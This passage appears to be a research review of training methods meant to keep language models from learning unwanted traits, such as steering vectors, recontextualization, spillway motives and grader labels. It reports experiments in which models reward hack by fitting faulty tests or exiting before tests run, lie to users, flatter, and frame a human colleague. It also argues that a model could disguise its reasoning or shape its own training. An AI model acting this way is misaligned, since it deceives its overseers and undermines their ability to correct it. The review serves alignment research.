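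Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to compute a vector for a trait such as "evil":

1. A model answers a set of questions under a prompt that asks for the trait, then under a prompt that asks for its opposite. Another model discards answers that don't fit.
2. The researchers run the model they want to steer on both sets of answers and average its activations over all the answer tokens.
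3. They subtract one average from the other, which gives one vector v per layer.

Steering adds εv to one layer's activations h at every token. The coefficient ε sets the strength, and a negative ε steers away from the trait.

The vector therefore starts out as the average effect of a prompt. But a prompt can affect each token differently, while the vector adds the same numbers at every token. Its effect on the output still varies with the context because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, that effect depends on the existing activations and the layers that follow.

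### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues introduced these trait vectors in 2025 as "persona vectors", with an automatic method that needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Lambert lists several uses, including monitoring a model's character and suppressing a trait after training. In preventative steering, the use most relevant here, the developer adds the vector during training and removes it afterward. Like an inoculation adapter, the vector supplies the unwanted trait, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. Chen and colleagues found that this suppressed unwanted traits while largely preserving scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

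*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* applied the method to teaching a model new facts, which can make it hallucinate more. A true fact the model has never seen looks much like an invented one, so training on such facts may teach it to state things it doesn't know. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 different conversations. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%.

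They then looked for the steering strength that would bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering the finished model away from hallucination cut its accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered its MMLU score. Preventative steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, to 79%, and left the MMLU score intact.

The researchers also used preventative steering on harmless medical answers, including some that the model wrote itself. This data shouldn't teach any new trait, yet sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The formula k · (r − p) may explain this. With the vector on, the model shows the trait more often than its training answers do, so p is higher than r and the update reduces the trait. Once the developer removes the vector, only that reduction remains. Preventative steering can therefore train a model against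 a trait that is absent from the data.

### A vector and a prompt on the same data

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers, such as advice on breaking down someone's mental resistance. To make the comparison fair, they first trained on the same answers in capital letters and chose strengths at which both methods let through about half of the capitalization. At those strengths, the methods protected about equally well. The model's "evil" score, out of 100, was 91.7 without protection, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with prompting.

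The methods differed much more on models that were already evil. When Grant and colleagues continued training a strongly evil model on the same kind of data, the vector lowered its score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while the prompts, which rotated among three wordings, lowered it by 0.7. One fixed prompt worked better, but on a moderately evil model it lowered the score by only 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for the vector.

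The gradients show a similar difference. Without the prompts or the vector, the training data pushed the model's activations toward the evil direction. The prompts brought this push close to zero, and the vector reversed it. The prompts also made the training answers easier for the model to predict, while the vector at full strength made them harder. A weaker vector made them easier to predict, especially at a strength of about 0.75, roughly where the push changed direction. So the vector at full strength supplies more of the trait than the data contain, and training corrects for the excess.

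This doesn't fully explain either method. When the researchers deleted the part of the gradient along the evil direction, the vector still protected, though less well, and the prompts worked as well as before. Vectors computed from the average shift that the prompts caused in the activations also did not reproduce the prompts' effect on the gradient. Evidently, this average shift doesn't capture everything a prompt does during training.

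Neither method worked merely as a cue. The model kept 98% of its evil score with a random vector of the same length, and 97% with random sentences as prompts. Riché and Warncke, by contrast, found that irrelevant prompts could suppress traits. But when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt for testing, most of the evil that remained in the protected models disappeared too, so some of it was tied to the training context.

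Preventative steering can also work for behaviors that prompts fail to elicit. Riché and colleagues tried it on three such behaviors, and it worked for two. In other cases prompts work better. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grant and colleagues' prompts reduced the evil score to 0.9, while the vector left it at 55.8. Their hallucination vector hardly protected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (86.0, compared with 99.3 without it), although the follow-up study had succeeded with that trait on the same model. The follow-up steered every layer rather than one, and its training data were true.

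All these experiments used fine-tuning on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning with the vector kept on, the model trains on its own steered rollouts, so r starts equal to p and there is no excess to correct. The trait would then change only if it affected the reward. Preventative steering might therefore protect much less in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning.

### Steering built into the weights

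A developer can also make steering permanent by editing the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive further training. If d is the direction for refusing requests, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix whose output goes into the model's activations, the edit is

W′ = W − d dᵀW

Multiplying by dᵀ gives dᵀW′ = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix's output has no component along d. Reversing the sign strengthens a direction instead, and the researchers used this to make answers shorter.

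They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained them further in two ways: fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, and reinforcement learning from a reward model on a different dataset.

| | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After further fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
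| After further reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

Fine-tuning restored most of the refusals, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained one. The fine-tuning data contained little that contradicted brevity, and brevity mostly survived, though one of the five models lost it completely. Reinforcement learning preserved both edits, but it used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself preserves edits better than fine-tuning.

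The edit itself stayed in the weights. In every run, further training restored less than 2% of the original strength along the edited direction, even in models that had gone back to refusing. These models apparently refused through a different mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

Blank and colleagues found that a student model's activations had moved along the vector for its teacher's prompt, which is good evidence that the trait carried over. A lack of movement along an aid's vector is weaker evidence that the disposition was not learned, because the model could have learned it by another route. Anyone checking whether an aid's disposition has survived in a model therefore also has to look at what the model does.

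### Steering only while the model samples

Few experiments with language models use the set-up closest to the running example, in which steering is on while the model generates rollouts and off during the update.

Zeng and colleagues trained a model using steering vectors that point from failed toward successful rollouts. Tested without steering, their Qwen3-1.7B-Base model averaged 30.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 25.5% after plain GRPO. Steering the trained model at test time added only half a point, and steering the GRPO model added even less. The vectors therefore helped mainly by changing the rollouts the model trained on.

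Their controls bear directly on the three views:

| Vectors used in training | Average accuracy without steering |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 25.5% |
| Random directions | 27.8% |
| Reversed, from success toward failure | 27.9% |
| From failure toward success | 30.3% |

Steering in random directions produced almost half of the gain, so that much came from variety alone. The reversed vectors are the most informative case because they pushed the model toward failure during training, yet it still did better than with no steering. It should have done worse if models adopt whatever behavior an aid brings out. This fits the view that the reward determines what the model learns. It is an easy case for that view, though, because the reward penalizes failure directly, whereas a fixation on tests might not affect the reward at all.

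Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, steered toward traits instead. For each problem, their model wrote answers at several strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The update used the unsteered model's probabilities, with no importance weight to correct for the steering. The reward was

(reward for the task) + α · (steering strength)

where α is a constant. If all the answers to a problem are correct, the first term cancels out in the group average, and the answer with the strongest steering gets the highest advantage. So the method pays the model to write as if steered.

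One target was how expert or elementary an explanation sounds. The researchers compared steering with a written instruction, using both only for sampling and removing them for the update. In the table, higher scores mean a more expert style. All the models answered without an aid.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro, expert wanted | MMLU-Pro, elementary wanted | MATH, expert wanted | MATH, elementary wanted |
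|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Instruction while sampling | 30.5 | 26.1 | 39.8 | 20.1 |
| Steering while sampling | 64.3 | 12.4 | 46.1 | 19.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, the steered style carried over to the unaided model far better than the instructed one. This doesn't show that vectors transfer better than text, because the run with instructions used the standard GRPO objective, which has no reward tied to the strength of the aid. When every rollout in a group has the same instruction and the reward ignores style, GRPO does little to reinforce the style.

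That makes the results on MATH more surprising. There the instruction moved the style in whichever direction it had specified, more expert or more elementary, almost as far as steering did. If the reward covered only correct answers, this is evidence for internalization, since it is unlikely that both styles helped the model get answers right.

Zhang and colleagues also found one difference between steering and instructions. The unsteered model assigned a much higher probability to steered answers than to answers written under an instruction, especially for the expert style. Steered answers should therefore be easier for an unaided model to learn, because they are closer to what it would have written anyway. The lower probability of instructed answers might explain why removing the hint from the update worked poorly for Liao and colleagues.

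### Guided decoding as a second reward

Guided decoding adds a score to the model's preferences before the sampler picks a token. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as the log-probability of the text plus λ times a score for where the text is heading. For a single token v, sampling then follows

q(v) ∝ π(v) · exp(λ · s(v))

where s is the score and λ its strength. In the earlier example, where the model gave "sort" 60%, "count" 30% and "sum" 10%, a score that multiplies "count" by 4 changes these to 32%, 63% and 5%. Because no token drops to zero, importance weights still work, unlike with a teacher that rules tokens out.

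In contrastive decoding, the score is the difference between the log-probabilities from two models, or from one model under two prompts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) interprets this difference as an implicit reward.

A prompt c fits the same formula. If s(v) is log π(v|c) − log π(v) and λ is 1, then π(v) cancels, leaving exactly the model's behavior with the prompt. A steering vector also fits, with the steered probabilities in place of the prompted ones. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) proves a related result for robots, where steering reweights the controller's own distribution of actions.

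If each answer is as likely under one aid as under another, and the developer removes both aids before the update, training with either one produces the same model. In this set-up, a steering vector, a prompt and a decoding score can affect training differently only through the text they tend to produce.

Suppose s scores whole answers, and a developer trains plain π on guided answers until it matches their distribution. The trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to π · exp(λs), where π is the starting model's probability. This is also the best policy for reinforcement learning with s as the reward and a penalty of strength 1/λ for moving away from the starting model. Training on guided answers without filtering or weighting them therefore amounts to rewarding the guide's score. If answers that talk about tests score higher, the model learns to talk about tests, even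 if the developer never meant to reward that.

The outcome changes if the guidance stays on during the update. If 63% of the training answers use "count" at this point, the guided model already uses it at that rate, so π has nothing to learn. Preventative steering relies on the same argument, but with a vector instead of a score.

### How AlphaGo Zero absorbed its search

The best-known case of a model taking over its guidance is AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It alternated between searching for better moves and training a network to play them without the search, a method called expert iteration. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, set out the steps for this family of programs:

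1. The network gives each legal move a a probability P(a).
2. The search runs many simulated continuations. Each one follows the move with the highest value of Q(a) plus a bonus, where Q(a) estimates how well the move turns out. The bonus is roughly proportional to P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)), where N is the total number of simulations and N(a) the number that tried this move. Promising moves that the search has rarely tried therefore get more attention.
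3. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes the training target. If 80 out of 100 simulations chose a move, the network learns to give it 80%.
4. The improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

Over training, the network learns to choose, without search, the moves that the search found. Although this looks like internalization, the first and third views predict the same result, because the search favors moves that lead to wins and winning is also the reward. A move also contains no written reasoning from which the network could pick up an unwanted attitude.

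Similar work with language models is fairly recent. In June 2025, *TreeRL* (2025) noted that few researchers had built tree search into reinforcement learning for reasoning, and *DeepSearch* (2025) observed a few months later that most methods used search only at test time. Search can give early steps too much weight in training, because many finished answers can share them. *TreeRL* gives a step less weight the more finished answers branch from it. Without this correction, its accuracy was 1.9 points lower on average.

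Molfetta and colleagues trained programs to play board games, recorded 50 simulations for each decision, and turned the records into written reasoning that compared a good move with an alternative. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on this reasoning. Without any search, its win rate on games it hadn't trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The gain in mathematics can't come from learning particular moves. The model may have learned a general habit of comparing options, but a base model can also improve just by learning to present its answers in the expected format. Either way, the search supplied demonstrations for the model to learn from, since a different program did the searching.

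*Q-Steer* (2026) is closer to sampling under guidance. It uses estimates of each possible next token's value to guide a model that generates molecules, and leaves the training objective unchanged. It also includes a useful control that shuffles the estimates among the tokens, which tests whether the guidance helps because of the information in the estimates or only because it disturbs the model's choices.

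### Testing a steered fixation on tests

None of these studies steered a model toward an attitude that the reward ignored and then checked for that attitude with steering turned off. The three views imply different results for such an experiment. For example, a developer could replace the prompt "pass the tests at any cost" with a steering vector for a fixation on tests, use it only for sampling, and reward only honest code.

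On the internalization view, the unaided model becomes more fixated on tests, and its activations probably shift along the vector even outside programming. On the conditional view, the model shows little fixation in ordinary use. Because the vector was absent during the update, the model could tie the fixation only to something else present, such as programming problems in general. If the vector had stayed on during the update, the fixation should return when someone adds the vector again or when a prompt happens to shift the activations in the same direction. If the reward shapes the behavior, the fixation grows only if it helps the model write honest code.

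A developer could test this with controls like those of Zeng and colleagues, training one model with the fixation vector, one with its reverse and one with a random vector of the same length, then giving all three models problems with faulty tests. If models internalize what an aid elicits, the first should write code to fit the faulty tests most often and the second least often. If reward shapes what models learn and the fixation has no effect on success, all three should behave alike.

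The range of steering strengths would matter too. The theory behind *VSPO* assumes that steering toward a trait and steering away from it average out to the unsteered model. In the toy model with a = −4, the unsteered rate of the fixation is 1.8%. A vector that adds 4 raises it to 50%, but one that subtracts 4 lowers it only to 0.03%, so the average is about 25%. Balanced steering would therefore still make the fixation much more common in the rollouts unless the vector was weak.

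The experiment also needs a vector that captures the fixation, and steering vectors are often unreliable. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors work best for traits that affect the overall structure and style of a text, so the explanation styles in *VSPO* may have been well suited to steering.

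A steering vector that doesn't work as intended does limited harm if the developer uses it only for sampling, because the reward can still penalize the bad rollouts. In preventative steering, it could let the model learn the trait it was meant to prevent. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences in activations between examples with and without the behavior all pointed in a similar direction, which a developer can check before training. If the differences for "fixation on tests" were scattered, the phrase would probably cover several habits, and no single vector could replace the prompt.

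## Whether the reason given for a behavior changes how it generalizes

Two aids can lead a model to write the same honest code for different reasons. The instruction "pass the tests at any cost" makes the model focus on the tests. The instruction "people will rely on this program, so check it carefully" might raise the success rate just as much by making the model focus on the user. Both runs then reward the same code, but the finished models may still differ if they also learn the reason for writing it.

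### How exploration could select motives

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that training explores why a model acts as well as what it does. Bayes' rule shows how an aid could influence the motives. If m is a motive, its share among the rewarded rollouts is

P(m | reward) = P(m) · P(reward | m) / P(reward)

If every motive leads to reward equally often, the two reward terms cancel, and a motive's share of the successful rollouts equals P(m), its share of all rollouts. For example, if the line about passing tests brings out a fixation on tests in half of all rollouts, half of the successes show it too. If the line about users brings it out in 5% of rollouts, only 5% of the successes show it. The reward is the same in both runs, so the aid alone determines the mix of motives among the successes.

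The post argues that rewards constrain a model's motives even less than its actions, which could help developers. If developers block an action that earns reward, training pushes the model to get around the block, perhaps by hiding what it does. If they instead change the motive and leave the same actions available, the model loses no reward, so training is less likely to undo the change. But a capable model could also take advantage of this by writing successful answers that express the motives it prefers, and training would then reinforce them.

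The post lists three of its own weak points. A model might learn to give a harmless account of its behavior while something else drives that behavior, much as Khursheed's models generated arguments that their rules didn't apply before breaking them. An intervention might also change only what a model writes about its motives. Finally, none of the existing experiments cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from that of exploring actions.

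One reader objected that a developer could reward a good outcome only when principled reasoning led to it, which would make P(reward | m) in the formula differ between motives. Another replied that using a judge that sees the reasoning would teach the model to disguise it. This reader preferred to fix the faulty task and restart from an earlier copy of the model. A third doubted that a character instilled before heavy reinforcement learning would survive it, because a network trained from scratch on reward alone probably wouldn't develop anything like a character.

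Some readers also proposed marking skills training with a tag, so that the model would treat ruthless behavior there as an exception. One of them noted that this is difficult because the developer wants the skills to spread beyond the tag but the values to stay tied to it. Developers want the same thing from an exploration aid.

### Training on good behavior under a bad prompt

Recontextualization is one way to control the reason given for a behavior. It trains the model on its answers under a more permissive prompt than the one used to generate them. To prevent deception, for example, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* samples answers under a neutral prompt or "be honest to the user", then trains on them under "lie to the user". The reward stays the same, even if it is flawed.

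When the training prompt invites lies, an honest answer teaches the model to be honest despite the invitation. If a lie slips through, the model learns it only in the context of an invitation to lie. The study that produced a reward hacker from honest code changed the prompt in the opposite direction. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner worked on both studies.

The earlier formula, in which the change in a behavior is proportional to r − p, shows why the direction matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model hacks 10% of the time under a discouraging prompt and 60% under a permissive one. The developer samples under the discouraging prompt, and a flawed reward favors hacks, so they make up 40% of the selected answers. Training on those answers under the same discouraging prompt increases hacking (0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30), while training on them under the permissive prompt reduces it (0.40 −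 0.60 = −0.20). If hacks had made up more than 60% of the selected answers, hacking would have increased under either training prompt.

The first experiment used requests that came with a crude scoring rule, such as counting keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, a language model scored them by that rule, and the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the highest-scoring answers. Ordinary training made the model game such rules more, but recontextualization with a sentence encouraging it to "overfit your response to the evaluation criteria" made it game them less than before training.

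The sampling and training prompts had to differ. When the team used the same prompt for both, gaming increased whether that prompt was neutral, encouraging or discouraging. The formula predicts this, because selection makes gaming more common in the data than the prompt alone would. The meaning of the training prompt also mattered, since irrelevant prompts and prompts against gaming didn't help.

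The general request to overfit also worked better than a request for the exact trick that suited each task. This counts against Mallen's account, which implied that recontextualization would need specific prompts because the model hadn't produced the answers under the permissive prompt.

The second experiment used simple Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so only code that passed the wrong test could earn the full reward. Recontextualized models generally scored better than models with standard training on a measure that counted both hacks and correct solutions.

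### A detector that misses some lies

The third experiment used reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward that could favor deception. The team trained a lie detector that caught 70% of lies and used it to score example answers. Honest answers scored 1, lies the detector caught scored −1, and lies it missed scored 2. The team then trained the reward model on these scores.

At a detection rate of 70%, the average lie scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, which is worse than honesty. Lying scores better than honesty only for kinds of lies that the detector catches less than a third of the time, so the best strategy is to find those lies.

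The team scored each deceptive answer as zero and every other answer by its training reward. By this measure, three prompt swaps (honest to lie, honest to neutral and neutral to lie) all did better than standard training with any one of the three prompts. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model could also prevent deception, but it limited the training reward.

The team later found that part of the benefit came from the algorithm. Once the prompt had changed, GRPO's clipping restrained the updates enough that even random instructions could help. The meaning of the instructions still mattered, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of giving reasons than it first appears.

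Keeping the "lie to the user" prompt for both sampling and training is equivalent to inoculation prompting, and it did not outperform the other standard runs. One of the researchers suggested that the prompt stops some of the lying from generalizing but also makes lies more common in the rollouts, and that these two effects roughly cancel.

With a detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training did better:

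| | Deceptive answers | Reward, with deception counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Standard training | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualization, neutral to lie | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The gap in deception is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Still, recontextualization had no benefit here and seems to have lowered reward somewhat. One reader concluded that it isn't a safe default for a developer who doesn't know whether the reward is flawed.

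### The cost to following instructions

Recontextualization trains a model on answers that don't do what the prompt asks, which could teach it to follow instructions less closely. The lie-detector experiment swapped in the instruction "lie to the user" for every answer, though only 25% of the model's answers were deceptive at the start of training.

A fourth experiment measured this drawback. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward for quality plus a smaller reward for sycophancy. On questions that tempt a model to flatter, recontextualization reduced sycophancy and gave about the same quality as standard training. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 60.1 before this training, 57.6 after standard training and about 55.5 after each kind of recontextualization.

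A reader suggested that the method might work because the model learns to misbehave when the prompt invites it and to behave well otherwise. If so, the misbehavior should return in full under prompts that invite it. The team had already tested the models with such prompts. Misbehavior was more common there than under neutral prompts, but that was also where recontextualization reduced it most compared with standard training, so these models hadn't simply learned to misbehave only when invited.

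The method samples under prompts that discourage misbehavior, which limits its use with exploration aids. In the running example, the permissive line made honest solutions frequent enough to reward, so sampling under "write general code" instead might leave the success rate at one in 10,000. A developer could sample with an aid that doesn't encourage the bad motive, such as a plan for the solution, and add the permissive line only for the update.

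### Learning the same hacks from prompts and from documents

A motive matters most if it spreads beyond the task, as in emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when models learned to reward hack in its own training environments, they also became misaligned on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models and environments that anyone can inspect.

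They trained models on programming problems that three tricks could defeat, including one that exits the program before the tests run. The models learned about the tricks in three ways, which makes the study a rough comparison of aids:

- The prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them.
- About 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts described the tricks, and the model trained on these before reinforcement learning. The prompt didn't mention them.
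- The model had both the documents and the prompt, a combination that the team ran by accident.

The score below is the average rate of misaligned answers over six tests. Each figure is one of the runs that the team listed.

| Model | Prompt | Documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.0%, 4.3% | 12.8%, 10.0% | 10.1%, 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 6.3%, 5.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | Did not learn to hack | 2.3% |

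Across the listed runs, scores were roughly 4–6% with the prompt, 6–13% with documents and 2–15% with both. Almost all of the difference comes from Olmo 7B. How Olmo 32B learned about the tricks hardly affected its scores.

Most of the difference also comes from one test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One Olmo 7B run with documents framed the colleague 65% of the time, which accounts for 10.8 of that run's 12.8 points. The listed Olmo 7B runs with only the prompt did so 18% of the time.

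The runs also differed in ways other than the aid. The Olmo runs that used only the prompt started from versions that the developer had already trained to follow instructions. The models that learned from documents started from an earlier stage and got a shorter course of instruction training afterwards. Each model had only two runs with documents, and the team chose most of the tested checkpoints by hand, just after hacking peaked. The documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reward training. They didn't raise Olmo 7B's score, but it drifted up somewhat even in a control run where hacking was impossible.

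In Olmo 7B, the prompted models did better than the others, even though they had hacked after the prompt asked them not to. If the reason behind a hack determined how far it generalized, we might expect these models to do worst. Given the confounds, the result is only weak evidence against that idea.

Golechha and colleagues also tried six variants of the prompt on Olmo 7B, including requests to hack and statements that hacking was fine. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, rates were highest with these inoculation prompts, whereas Anthropic had found that such prompts helped. The runs used a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in other runs with that penalty, models more often reasoned about an honest solution and then hacked anyway. The team suspects that a hack with no reasoning behind it generalizes less, which would leave inoculation little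 to prevent. That would fit the argument about motives, but they compared only a couple of runs.

### A reason in the prompt or in the model's beliefs

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the effect of the reason more directly. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described possible hacks in the prompt. In some runs, they added a reason why hacking was acceptable. In others, they first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

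The documents seemed to work, since the model afterwards spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved more of its own hacked answers. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to hack without any excuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in the runs with documents and 0.25 to 0.36 in those without an excuse. When the excuse was in the prompt instead, misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

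This comparison helps separate the effect of the reason from the effect of an unfamiliar setting. The plain hacking runs also had a special training prompt that described the hacks, and the misalignment tests used quite different scenarios, but the misalignment still spread. Adding the excuse kept it from spreading, so the excuse's meaning probably mattered. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been an even better control, because Riché and Warncke found that such sentences can suppress traits by themselves.

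The documents' failure is harder to interpret. They had already raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning, although the main result held without that test. Jose and Stastny think the documents were too weak to break a link between cheating and other bad behavior that the model had learned from its original training text. As a check, they wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right. These documents did create a new link. After the model was trained on them, reinforcement learning on hackable problems made its reasoning more consequentialist, which didn't happen without the documents.

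Other evidence on whether the effects of training on documents last is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the effects lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they mostly disappeared when the model learned to reason.

The result also shows why asking a model about its motives is a poor test. Self-reports from the model with the documents described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, yet that model became the most misaligned.

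### Giving the model a harmless motive

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes giving a model a motive before reinforcement learning begins. The motive, named after the channel that lets excess water safely past a dam, would be a desire to score well on the current task, like a student's desire for good grades. If training then rewards a hack, it should strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power.

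The desire must also be easy to satisfy. When the model is deployed, the developer tells it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The model then has no reason to hack, and its other motives, which the developer hopes are good, guide its behavior. This fails if the model hacks out of habit instead of for the score. Training might also tie useful skills to score-seeking, just as it might tie them to a prompt under the conditional view, and the model would then try less hard once its score is guaranteed.

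*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, a follow-up from May 2026, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. The model was first trained on documents about an AI with the spillway motive, then on 200 examples of that AI hacking because its desire for a score was unsatisfied. During reinforcement learning, every problem had a faulty test that made hacking the only way to earn the reward. The prompt stated that the desire was unsatisfied during reinforcement learning and satisfied at test time.

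| Training | Hacking at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway motive, with the 200 examples | About 10% |
| Spillway motive, documents only | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the exact hack | About 0% |

The inoculated models had no preparation before reinforcement learning, so the comparison favors the spillway.

A change of prompt alone can't explain the 10%. The model that had only the documents was tested with the same change from "unsatisfied" to "satisfied", and its hacking carried over completely. But the 200 examples may have taught the model to hack or not depending on those words. In one of them, the AI mentions in its reasoning that it would have written honest code if its desire had been satisfied.

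Another result supports the switch explanation. When the prompt said the desire was unsatisfied, the trained model hacked even on simple problems with correct tests, where honest code would have earned full marks and a model that wanted a high score would have had no need to hack. The researchers attribute this to the 200 examples, none of which showed an unsatisfied AI solving a problem honestly.

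The formula suggests a third explanation. After the examples, the model already hacked about 40% of the time when unsatisfied and almost never when satisfied. Reinforcement learning could therefore add only about 60 percentage points of hacking, so less of it could spread. In a few of the 95 runs, the model learned a lot of hacking in training but showed little in tests, or the reverse, so this explanation is incomplete.

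### Telling the model who is grading

Evaluation-conditioned training gives a different kind of reason by describing the person or program that grades each answer, so that the model can attribute a bad habit to a bad grader. When the model is in use, the developer describes a better grader than any in training.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried this with political writing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on slanted answers, each labeled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Then they tested it with the label "UNBIASED", which it hadn't seen in training. It treated opposing sides evenly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model reached 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the decline caused by the slanted data.

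In the most useful control, a model was trained on the same kinds of prompts, but with the labels shuffled so that they no longer matched the answers. It reached only 49.4%. Extra text and a new label at test time therefore gave no benefit unless the model had learned what the labels meant.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that appeared in the label as the grader's suggestibility. In the test, the suggestibility in the label was zero.

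| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The reward explains why the models without useful labels barely changed. If s is spread evenly over its range, it averages 1, so agreeing and correcting earn the same reward on average. With correct labels, the model can learn that correcting earns more whenever s is below 1. Harris and colleagues present the zero label as a stronger grader than any in training, but correcting had already earned more in about half of the training cases, so the model didn't have to generalize far. Even so, only six of the nine runs learned to use the labels.

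Both experiments show that a model can learn what a grader rewards and act on a new description of a grader. The developer controls this behavior through the description, unlike a motive that persists without one.

### Separating the reason from the setting

Readers of the spillway results asked for two controls that would help with most of these experiments. The first trains the model under a prompt unrelated to the motive and tests it under another such prompt, to measure how much hacking disappears just because the prompt changed. The second changes only a few words of the prompt between training and testing, so the reason changes but the setting stays familiar.

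In the running example, a developer could train three models with the same plan for solving each problem. One prompt would add that the tests must pass no matter what, another that people will rely on the program, and the third a fact about the planet Venus. Rewards and success rates would have to match across the three models because, under the Bayes formula, training can favor a motive that succeeds more often. The developer would then remove the added sentences and give all three models a problem with a faulty test.

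If reasons carry over, the first model should be the most likely to change its code to fit the faulty test, and the second the most likely to warn the user about the test. If only the unfamiliar setting matters, all three should behave alike. Running the experiment both with and without the sentence during the update would also show whether reasons carry over only when the model has to explain its answers without the sentence.
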